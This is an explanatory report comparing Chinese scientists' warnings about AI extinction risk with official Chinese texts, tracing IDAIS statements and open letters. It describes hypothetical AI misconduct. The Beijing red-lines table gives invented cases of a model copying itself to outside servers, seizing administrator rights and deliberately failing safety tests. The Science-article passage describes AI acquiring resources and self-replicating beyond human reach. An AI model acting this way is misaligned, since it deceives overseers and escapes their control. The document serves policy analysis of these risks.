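# Chinese scientists' warnings of human extinction from AI and what official Chinese documents say

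## The people, the documents and the words

Since 2023, several of China's best-known artificial intelligence (AI) scientists have publicly warned that the technology could threaten human survival. Some have signed international statements on the subject, including those of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. China's national plans for AI deal mostly with growth and with keeping the technology safe and controllable. This emphasis differs from that of the scientists' warnings, but Chinese officials were already talking about AI escaping human control in 2023.

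On 18 July 2023, a Chinese scientist and a Chinese diplomat addressed the same meeting of the UN Security Council. Britain, which held the presidency, had called the meeting, and Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described it as the Council's first formal meeting on AI. The scientist, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was one of the invited briefers. According to the Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), he told the members, "Both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction."

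He gave a separate reason for each period. In his view, today's systems process information without understanding it. He said people have found no way to stop them from exploiting human weaknesses, and that a system doing so would not know what a human being or death is. His long-term concern was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said nobody has given it a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. He asked for human control over all AI-enabled weapons and suggested that the Council set up a working group.

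Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, spoke later in the meeting. He thanked Zeng for his insights but did not respond to the extinction warning. The harms he listed were invasions of privacy, false information, inequality, lost jobs and use by terrorists. He then set out five principles. On ethics, he wanted to keep AI from becoming a runaway wild horse. On safety and controllability, he called for warning and response mechanisms, testing over a system's whole life cycle, and a guarantee that people could stop AI at critical moments. He said that risks beyond human control must not occur and that machines must not kill autonomously. The other three principles covered developing countries' access to AI, open cooperation and peaceful use, and he complained about developed countries that obstruct other countries' technology.

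Both men thought that people could lose control of AI. Zeng added that humans might then go extinct, and explained how. Zhang Jun moved from the loss of control to remedies, and his speech does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence".

The American delegate did not use those words either, and he never raised the possibility of humans losing control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres mentioned existential risks but attributed the warning to the technology's creators. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. China's ambassador came closer to the scientist's concern at this meeting than the American delegate did, though one meeting cannot establish a pattern. Reticence about extinction is not unique to Chinese diplomats, so Chinese politics alone may not explain it.

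Zeng spoke in English and Zhang Jun in Chinese, so the closest records of their words are the English and Chinese editions of the UN's transcript, respectively. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, also posted his own text as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). There he wrote of the risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", which is slightly stronger than the UN's wording. Either Zeng changed the sentence when he spoke or the UN's editors changed it.

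Zhang Jun's own words are in the Chinese edition of the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023). The horse is 脱缰的野马, a wild horse that has slipped its reins, and people must be able to press a 停止键, a stop button. The UN's English edition has "pause button", which makes the demand weaker than the one Zhang made. China's official translation, which the policy database AGORA keeps a copy of as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), has the better rendering, "stop button".

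Zeng's centre notes that the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, published the text of his warning the next day, including the sentence about extinction. China Daily (2023), another state newspaper, covered his briefing in a single sentence, about the need for a governance framework.

### Four scientists

Andrew Yao (姚期智) works on the theory of computation and is, according to the South China Morning Post, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He left Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI. TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) recounts that Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his service to the country, and that Yao's former students founded companies such as Megvii and Pony.ai.

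Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran the company's Asian research laboratory, and was president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019. The Committee of 100's *Ya-Qin Zhang* lists cloud computing, AI chips and autonomous driving among the businesses he built at Baidu. Since 2020 he has been the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a scholar of public policy and crisis management, not a computer scientist. At Tsinghua, he is dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance. He is probably the closest of the four to government, as Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) names him as director of the national expert committee on AI governance.

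Zeng Yi (曾毅, "Yi Zeng" in the UN record) is a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation and works on the ethics and governance of AI. In 2023 he also signed two of the best-known Western open letters on AI risk, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

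All four work, or have worked, at institutions that the Chinese state funds, and some advise the state, but that does not make their warnings state policy. Zeng told the Security Council that he was giving a "personal view". He spoke under a rule that lets the Council hear outside experts, not as a member of the Chinese delegation.

### What counts as an official text

MIRI's memo puts Xi, a vice premier, an ambassador and several professors in one bulleted list. It labels each speaker correctly, but a reader who skims it could mistake a professor's statement for a Chinese government position. Chinese texts on AI differ widely in what they can bind the state to do. The table ranks the main kinds of official text by political authority.

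| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it can commit the state to |
|---|---|---|
| Party decisions | The Communist Party's Central Committee | A direction that every ministry and province has to follow |
| Leaders' speeches | Xi Jinping and other top leaders | Priorities, which officials then turn into plans and rules |
| State Council plans | The State Council, China's cabinet | Targets and tasks for ministries and local governments |
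| Ministry rules | Ministries and regulators, often jointly | Duties for companies, with penalties |
| Standards-committee frameworks | Expert committees under a regulator | Nothing binding; an early view of future standards |

The order of legal force is different. China's Legislation Law ranks statutes of the national legislature above State Council regulations, and those above ministry rules. It gives no rank to Party resolutions, speeches and plans. A company can ignore a speech without breaking the law, but it cannot lawfully ignore the measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, issued with other ministries a few days before the Security Council met. A mention of extinction in a Party decision would therefore be the best evidence of what the leadership thinks, while a clause about loss of control in a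 ministry rule would have the most practical effect.

DigiChina's *Forum* published a set of expert comments on Xi's address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In it, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi's richest earlier remarks on AI came at study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Outsiders saw only summaries of those remarks, so a topic's absence from the published record is weak evidence that leaders never discussed it. A topic's position in a speech is also informative. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes in the same forum that safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks, or got a dutiful mention among other governance topics, and she reads its more prominent position in 2026 as a shift.

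TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is at the lower end of the table. It issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, which later editions have extended. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that the framework is not binding but may preview technical standards and possibly regulation. Within about four months of the first edition, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. A warning in such a framework therefore carries much less weight than a law, but more than an academic opinion.

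Zhang Jun's speech belongs to another class, diplomatic statements. He spoke for the state as an ambassador, so other governments can remind China of what he said. But his request for a stop button does not require Chinese companies to build one.

Much of what foreign readers quote as the Chinese view is not official at all:

- Think-tank reports commit nobody but their authors, even when the state pays for the research. Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report from a Tsinghua centre on the global governance of military AI, drew on a national social science grant; one of its two authors was an undergraduate in an engineering school.
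- Laboratory papers show what researchers measured or feared. They can supply evidence for a rule, and that is the limit of their authority.
- State-media articles are harder to place. An unsigned editorial in the People's Daily, the Party's own newspaper, usually follows the leadership's line. A signed opinion or an interview conveys the expert's view and shows that editors thought it fit to print. The paper's interview with Xue Lan about AI's dangers, which Pekingnology (2026) translated, is of this sort, and so is Zeng's article in the Global Times.

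### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as lasting subjection to machines. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale that need not end humanity, such as an engineered epidemic that kills fifty million people.

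Loss of control (失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The damage can range from trivial to total. For example, a faulty trading program could run out of control for ten minutes before engineers cut the power, without killing anyone. A Chinese document about loss of control may therefore have nothing to do with extinction. A terrorist group could also use an AI system it fully controls to design a pathogen, so a document about terrorism may concern millions of deaths.

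Chinese experts do not always distinguish existential from catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, whose examples of existential risk from AI were its use in developing weapons of mass destruction and the emergence of uncontrollable behaviour. By the definitions above, either might be existential or only catastrophic, depending on the extent of the harm.

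Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A red line is a capability or behaviour that no AI system should be allowed to have or show.

### Why word counts mislead

Counting how often scientists and officials write "AI safety", "control" or "existential risk" is not a reliable way to compare the two groups, because translation distorts the counts.

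The word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety, the absence of accidents, and security, protection against attacks and threats to the state. Zhang Jun used it thirteen times in his speech, and the UN's translators wrote "security" nine times and "safety" or "safe" four times. Their choices are sensible in context, but the phrase "AI safety" never appears in the English text. They translated 人工智能安全治理 as "AI security governance", while the English title of TC260's framework translates the same characters as "AI Safety Governance". Zhu and Su use 安全治理 when writing about lethal autonomous weapons. Global Times' *AI development highlights necessity of building a community with a shared future* (2023) presented the ambassador's speech as an appeal for AI "security".

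可控 (*kekong*), controllable, is just as ambiguous. Arcesati notes that control in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the common phrase 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable", the worry is usually about foreign suppliers. But 可控 can also refer to human control over AI itself. Mozambique's delegate told the Security Council of fears that AI might no longer be "safely controllable", and the UN's Chinese translators used 安全可控, the same four characters that Zhang Jun chose as the heading of his second principle. A count of 可控 would therefore include both procurement rules for domestic chips and warnings about AI escaping human control.

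Counting words can also miss a warning. Zhang Jun's speech does not contain 失控, the usual term for loss of control, but he expressed the same idea as 超出人类掌控的风险 (risks beyond human control). In the Chinese record, "existential risk" is 生存风险 (literally "survival risk"), but 生存 also appears in Chinese human-rights documents in the term for the right to subsistence, where it concerns food and livelihood. The least ambiguous term is 人类灭绝 (human extinction), which the translators used for Zeng.

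Officials and AI safety researchers may mean different things by the same word. Xi used the term 失控 (loss of control) in Shanghai in July 2026, which Arcesati calls his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She is not sure he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. Based on an essay published the day before in the Party's leading theory journal, she suspects he meant a broader idea of human control, one that includes people keeping their own judgment and power as they come to rely on machines.

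## The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have signed five statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety: at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. The Ditchley and Beijing statements mention "existential" risk. The word "extinction" does not appear in the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice or London statement, although the organisers had it in mind. FAR.AI's staff wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that the first meeting was meant to help prevent worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". The joint statements are more guarded than Zeng Yi's speech to the Security Council.

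### How the scientists produce a statement

The four scientists who convened the first meeting were Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists the partners as the centre itself (which Russell heads), the non-profit organisation FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation.

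The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of FAR.AI, has hosted the later meetings with local partners. It partnered with the Beijing Academy of AI in Beijing and the Berggruen Institute in Venice. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the 2025 meeting. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting.

The organisers also invite people who are not computer scientists. Xue Lan took part in Beijing as a governance expert, alongside people from Chinese AI companies. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement, as did an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

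Participants draft the statements quickly. In Beijing, they presented their research and discussed possible regulation on the first day, and agreed on a text by the end of it. On the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they took the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including 01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee. The Venice participants spent the first half of their meeting on the text and then presented it to policy experts, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The London participants drafted and signed their statement over three days.

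Three signatories, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the former diplomat Fu Ying, joined the Venice discussions remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), an account from the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded. The organisers' accounts report what the group agreed but not who argued for which phrase. A signature is good evidence that someone could accept the wording, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen it.

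The lists of signatories give most people's posts. However, the statements contain demands on governments and developers and no commitments by the signatories' employers, so it is safest to read the signatures as personal. Some signatories are close to the Chinese state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue Lan as an important external adviser to the State Council and Fu Ying as a former vice minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS lists Fu without a title. The dialogue itself adopted the Beijing and Venice statements, and no government is a party to either, although AGORA lists both as "enacted".

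### Who signed which statement

| | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |
| Fu Ying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |

Yao is the only one of the five who certainly signed every statement. Zhang Ya-Qin's name is missing from the list of Venice signatories that IDAIS published, but this is probably a clerical error. He helped to convene the Venice meeting, his institute published the statement under a headline that named him, and the organisers have elsewhere counted him as a signatory.

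*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua IIIS, 2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories. Neither it nor the account from Zhang's institute mentions Xue.

### Ditchley Park: an existential risk within decades

The Ditchley signatories wrote that users could already bypass developers' safety filters and that frontier AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", and warned that even systems that did what their designers intended could destabilise existing institutions. They concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

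The Chinese version of that sentence is firmer. It states that AI "will" (将) pose a risk to humanity's survival (生存性风险), where the English has "may". Perhaps the translator thought one expression of uncertainty was enough, since a risk is uncertain anyway.

The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would examine the developers of frontier models. Governments would also define red lines, and if a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers would have to show regulators, during training and again before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross these lines. The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on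 safety. They asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

They did not say where the red lines should be. Four of the nineteen signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

### Beijing: five red lines

Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories named misuse and loss of control as the sources of danger and expected both to grow as AI approached or passed human intelligence. They wanted a response like that of the Cold War, when scientists and governments on both sides worked together to avoid a nuclear catastrophe.

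The table gives the wording of each red line, with an invented example of a breach.

| Red line | Wording | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An AI system should not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | In a test, an AI agent copies its own model files to an outside server that nobody told it to use |
| Power seeking | An AI system should not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | An agent that maintains a company's computers gives itself administrator rights that its task does not require |
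| Assisting weapon development | An AI system should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", nor "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention" | A chatbot gives a person with little training workable instructions for making a virus more contagious |
| Cyberattacks | An AI system should not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | On a test network, a system breaks into a copy of a bank's payment software and disables it, with no person choosing the steps |
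| Deception | An AI system should not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how great its "likelihood or capability" of crossing the other lines is | A model recognises safety tests and fails them on purpose every time, so inspectors wrongly conclude that it cannot attack a bank |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, so a model that could copy itself without permission would breach the replication line even if it had never done so outside a laboratory. This standard is demanding because a developer has to find out what a model can do before anyone sees it misbehave. The line on power seeking concerns conduct, and the weapons line depends mainly on how much a system helps the people who use it. The signatories gave no thresholds for words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", so whoever applies the lines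 has to interpret them. They wrote that researchers should turn the lines into workable tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

The red line on replication also covers an AI system that creates a new system of similar or greater ability, so a model that designs its own successor without approval would breach it. But it allows self-improvement that people have explicitly approved and are helping with. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites this red line as the scientists' response to the risks of AI systems that carry out AI research.

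On enforcement, the signatories wanted countries to start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability immediately. National regulators would then adopt globally aligned requirements, and an international audit would check them. A country whose rules fell short could lose access to global markets for its AI. Developers would have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories also repeated the Ditchley call for developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety.

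Of the 24 people on the published list, 13 worked in China or, like Fu Ying, had made their careers there. Five of them are in the table of signatures. The other eight signatories were Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, all leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI; Yang Yaodong of Peking University; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. Some of these people were asking governments to restrict the kind of products their own companies make.

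### Venice: preparing for emergencies, proving safety, checking claims

The Venice meeting was about how to enforce the Beijing lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that losing control of advanced AI, or using it maliciously, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". It does not use the word "existential". The official Chinese translation uses 失控 for loss of control and, unlike the English, mentions misuse first.

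They used "global public good" to mean that every country benefits from AI safety, and that states should therefore cooperate on it even while they compete on AI capabilities. They made three proposals.

**Emergency preparedness.** Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to domestic AI accidents and catastrophic risks. These authorities would meet in a new international body and agree on a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure of information about models, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. The body might later set verification standards, and states could reward compliance or punish non-compliance, for example through market access. The signatories ultimately wanted an international regime to stop anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

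**Safety assurance.** Developers would have to show their own government that a system would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The signatories proposed early-warning thresholds at a level of capability below the red lines. For the red line on self-replication, the threshold might be a model's success at some of the steps needed to copy itself. A model below the threshold would need only limited tests, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would need access to the company's staff, systems and records. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer continued training or released the model. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that could shut a model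 down if it ran outside the conditions it was designed for.

**Verification.** If China and the United States each promised to keep dangerous models in check, neither would have a good way to confirm the other's claims. The signatories therefore wanted research on techniques that would let a state check a developer's test results without exposing secrets, and eventually check other states' declarations of large training runs. They listed independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible methods. They wanted governments and philanthropists around the world to fund the research so that no single state controlled it.

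The official text calls on the funders to increase the funds to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a report for a magazine he edits, Gardels gives the figure as a third. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting, and may have been working from an earlier draft. If so, the group weakened the figure before publication. But he also wrote that the first dialogue was at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley, so the discrepancy could equally be his mistake.

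The Chinese signatories included several participants from the Beijing meeting, Zhipu AI's chief scientist Tang Jie, and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua.

### Shanghai: deception in today's systems

In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai, in the days before the World AI Conference, to discuss deception, the last of the Beijing red lines. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the signatories saw growing evidence that advanced future systems might deceive people and escape their control. They also said that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, and took the new sentence as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia AI was not a neutral observer, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, had signed the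 statement, but the text does show the change from future to present tense.

The signatories demanded that frontier developers assure safety through rigorous evaluations and monitoring before and after release. They wanted states to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, and an international body to coordinate the standards. They also called for investment in "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems that are safe from the outset and do not depend on safeguards added later.

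The new red lines were to cover behaviour, which IDAIS described as actions that AI must never take. Most of the Beijing lines covered what a system was able to do. A system that was able to copy itself but never did could breach the Beijing line and still comply with a behavioural one. States might find a behavioural line easier to agree on, but they would give up some of the margin of safety that the Beijing wording provided.

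Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed. So did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun, and Gao Qiqi, a professor of international relations at Fudan University. Zhou Bowen, director of the co-hosting Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended, but his name is not on the published list. Two other signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that tests AI, advises on policy and helps write standards. Their signatures show that concern about AI undermining human control had reached people who work on Chinese AI standards, though they do not commit the institute.

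### London: hackers and pathogens first

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that had belonged to states. They had in mind attacks that could shut down hospitals, water supplies or power grids. They wrote that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They saw the same pattern developing more slowly in biology, where AI might let far more people attempt attacks with engineered pathogens.

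They addressed the United States and China by name as countries with a particular responsibility to coordinate. For cyberattacks, they asked for:

- thresholds of capability, set jointly by governments and developers, that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay, with a "legal compact" behind them in addition to voluntary promises;
- early access for defenders whom developers have vetted, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them;
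- identity checks on users of the most capable systems, and exchange of information about threats, including across borders.

The signatories wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models, because nobody can recall such a model after release. They also wanted governments to require companies that make DNA and other genetic material to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They proposed tiers of oversight like those for biological laboratories, so that developers would not be the only judges of how dangerous their systems are.

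The signatories mentioned loss of control only in the last paragraph, where they called the trouble in cybersecurity a warning about biology and about the wider risks ahead, "including loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems".

The official Chinese translation gives a smaller economic loss than the English original and a death toll about ten times larger. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives (数千亿美元, 数千万条生命). By the definitions used here, the harm in either version is catastrophic but well short of existential.

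### Milder texts or more specific ones

The later statements describe the worst possible outcome in milder terms. In 2023 the signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk, and in Beijing they still wrote of "catastrophic or even existential" risks. The word "existential" does not appear in the Venice and London statements. In London the signatories wrote mostly of "societal-scale" harm, which a country could suffer and recover from.

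The signatories became more alarmed about timing. The Ditchley statement placed existential risk in "the coming decades", and the Beijing statement placed it "within our lifetimes". The Venice statement said catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time", the Shanghai statement said some systems were already undermining their makers' controls, and the London statement gave the world a year. The later claims are also easier to check. By the spring of 2027 it will be clear whether the London forecast about cyberattacks was right, whereas no observation today could settle the Ditchley claim.

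Between Ditchley and London, the demands became stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The London signatories wanted legal obligations and described in detail what should trigger them, but their triggers for delayed release concern cyber capabilities. The Ditchley signatories had wanted every model above a capability threshold to be registered, whatever the danger, and any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately. The London text omits both demands, along with the fixed share of research budgets. A government could carry out every London recommendation and still have no general power to halt a system that was escaping human control.

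The choice of topic explains part of this. The Venice signatories built the Beijing red lines into their own proposals, so leaving out "existential" hardly amounted to withdrawing the earlier warning. The Ditchley signatories had also begun with misuse, so it was not a new concern. The London participants met to discuss AI-enabled attacks, and they presented the cyber threat as a case of AI advancing faster than the world can prepare, which they had warned about before. There may also have been a diplomatic reason for the topic. Criminals and terrorists threaten both the United States and China, and a warning about them does not require either government to accept that its own companies are building something uncontrollable. The London signatories stressed the "common threat", but this does not prove that they chose the topic for that reason.

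A later event also counts against a general change of mind. On 30 April 2026, eleven days after the London meeting ended, Xue Lan spoke on Capitol Hill at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened, titled "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, described it as a joint warning. Xue is not a confirmed London signatory, so his appearance cannot show what Yao or Zhang now think. But an adviser to the State Council was willing to speak under that title in Washington, and his institute used the word "existential" in its headline.

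## Chinese endorsements of extinction warnings, and Chinese doubts

The organisers of the IDAIS meetings choose the participants, who then negotiate the wording of a statement, whereas the wording of an open letter is already fixed when scientists are asked to sign it. Chinese scientists have signed several such letters since 2023, including one explicitly about extinction. At least three of them also co-wrote an article in the journal Science, in which they described extinction as a possible outcome. But Chinese scientists make up a small share of the names on these documents, and other Chinese experts have argued in public that such fears should not hold AI back.

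### The open letters and the Science article

In the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The letter contains a question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but not the word "extinction". Zeng Yi signed it. According to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, some experts in mainland China and Hong Kong also supported it because they thought AI was advancing "too fast". The institute counts 31,810 signatures but does not break them down by country.

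The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) found Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua among the more than 370 signatories at launch. The three made up less than 1% of the total.

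The list later grew. Of the first 690 or so signatories on a copy from October 2024, nine (about 1.3%) worked for Chinese employers or, in one case, ran a foreign company's business in China. Besides the original three, they include professors in Beijing and Wuhan, a research director at SenseTime, a research scientist at ByteDance and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Another three signatories were academics at Hong Kong universities. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, but none of the nine headed a Chinese company that develops AI models. Yao and Xue Lan are not among the 690. The list gives employers, not nationalities, so these figures leave out Chinese scientists who work abroad.

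*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, gives the reasoning that a one-sentence statement has no room for. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue wrote it with Bengio, Hinton and other colleagues. They argue that developers train AI by rewarding certain results, but the reward rarely captures exactly what developers want, and the training data cannot cover every situation the system will meet. The system may therefore pursue goals that nobody intended. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across the world's servers so that nobody can stop it. It may also gain influence without scheming, because companies, governments and armies might hand over important work to it for the sake of efficiency.

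The paper warned that without enough caution, people could irreversibly lose control of AI, and that the end might be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". It acknowledged uncertainty about how quickly AI would develop, but called on governments to prepare for the possibility that systems will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. It estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and repeated the demand from Ditchley Park that a third of research budgets go to safety.

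Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management posted the article with a Chinese translation, which keeps the word "extinction" (灭绝) but is less exact about the remedies. The authors wanted governments to be ready to "license" the development of systems that could evade human control, but the translators wrote "manage" (管理). That is vaguer, since management doesn't necessarily require developers to get permission before they start. The change may not have been deliberate, because the translators kept the demand that governments be ready to suspend such development altogether.

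The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, is the only one of the letters that all four scientists are known to have signed. It calls on governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It covers engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the growing difficulty of keeping AI under human control, but not extinction. In July 2026 the campaign's website displayed 65 individual signatories, of whom only the four scientists (about 6%) had posts in mainland China. The organisers claim more than 300 prominent supporters, so the share among all supporters may be much lower.

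Four Chinese organisations also joined the call: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Research Institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (whose dean is Zeng), and Z.ai (the name the developer Zhipu AI uses abroad). The organisers did not ask signatories to endorse particular red lines, and warned that their list of possible examples might not reflect every signatory's views. The Chinese signatures therefore do not imply support for one of those examples, a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring.

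A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further than any earlier letter. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute's publicity was mostly for an American audience. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) named Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and several Nobel laureates, but no Chinese supporters, and gave the results of an American opinion poll. The institute's website has since shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures, and the lower figure includes 5,000 from a separate petition. The proportion of Chinese names on a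 mass petition like this would reveal little about Chinese scientists.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Science article, May 2024 | Red lines call, September 2025 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Unconfirmed | Not among the names checked | Author | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Unconfirmed | Yes | Author | Yes | Yes |
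| Xue Lan | Unconfirmed | Not among the names checked | Author | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Not named as an author | Yes | Unconfirmed |

A signatory of the extinction statement accepts that AI could cause extinction and that preventing it deserves a high priority, but need not think it likely or support any particular measure. The superintelligence statement makes a drastic demand, but someone could sign it without believing that AI could cause extinction, because the organisers' preamble also lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security. Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. A developer who could not meet the conditions would still have to stop.

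People who co-author an article commit themselves to its reasoning, and critics can attack any step of it. This matters most for Yao and Xue, because the evidence that they believe in extinction risk comes from the Science article, not the better-known statement.

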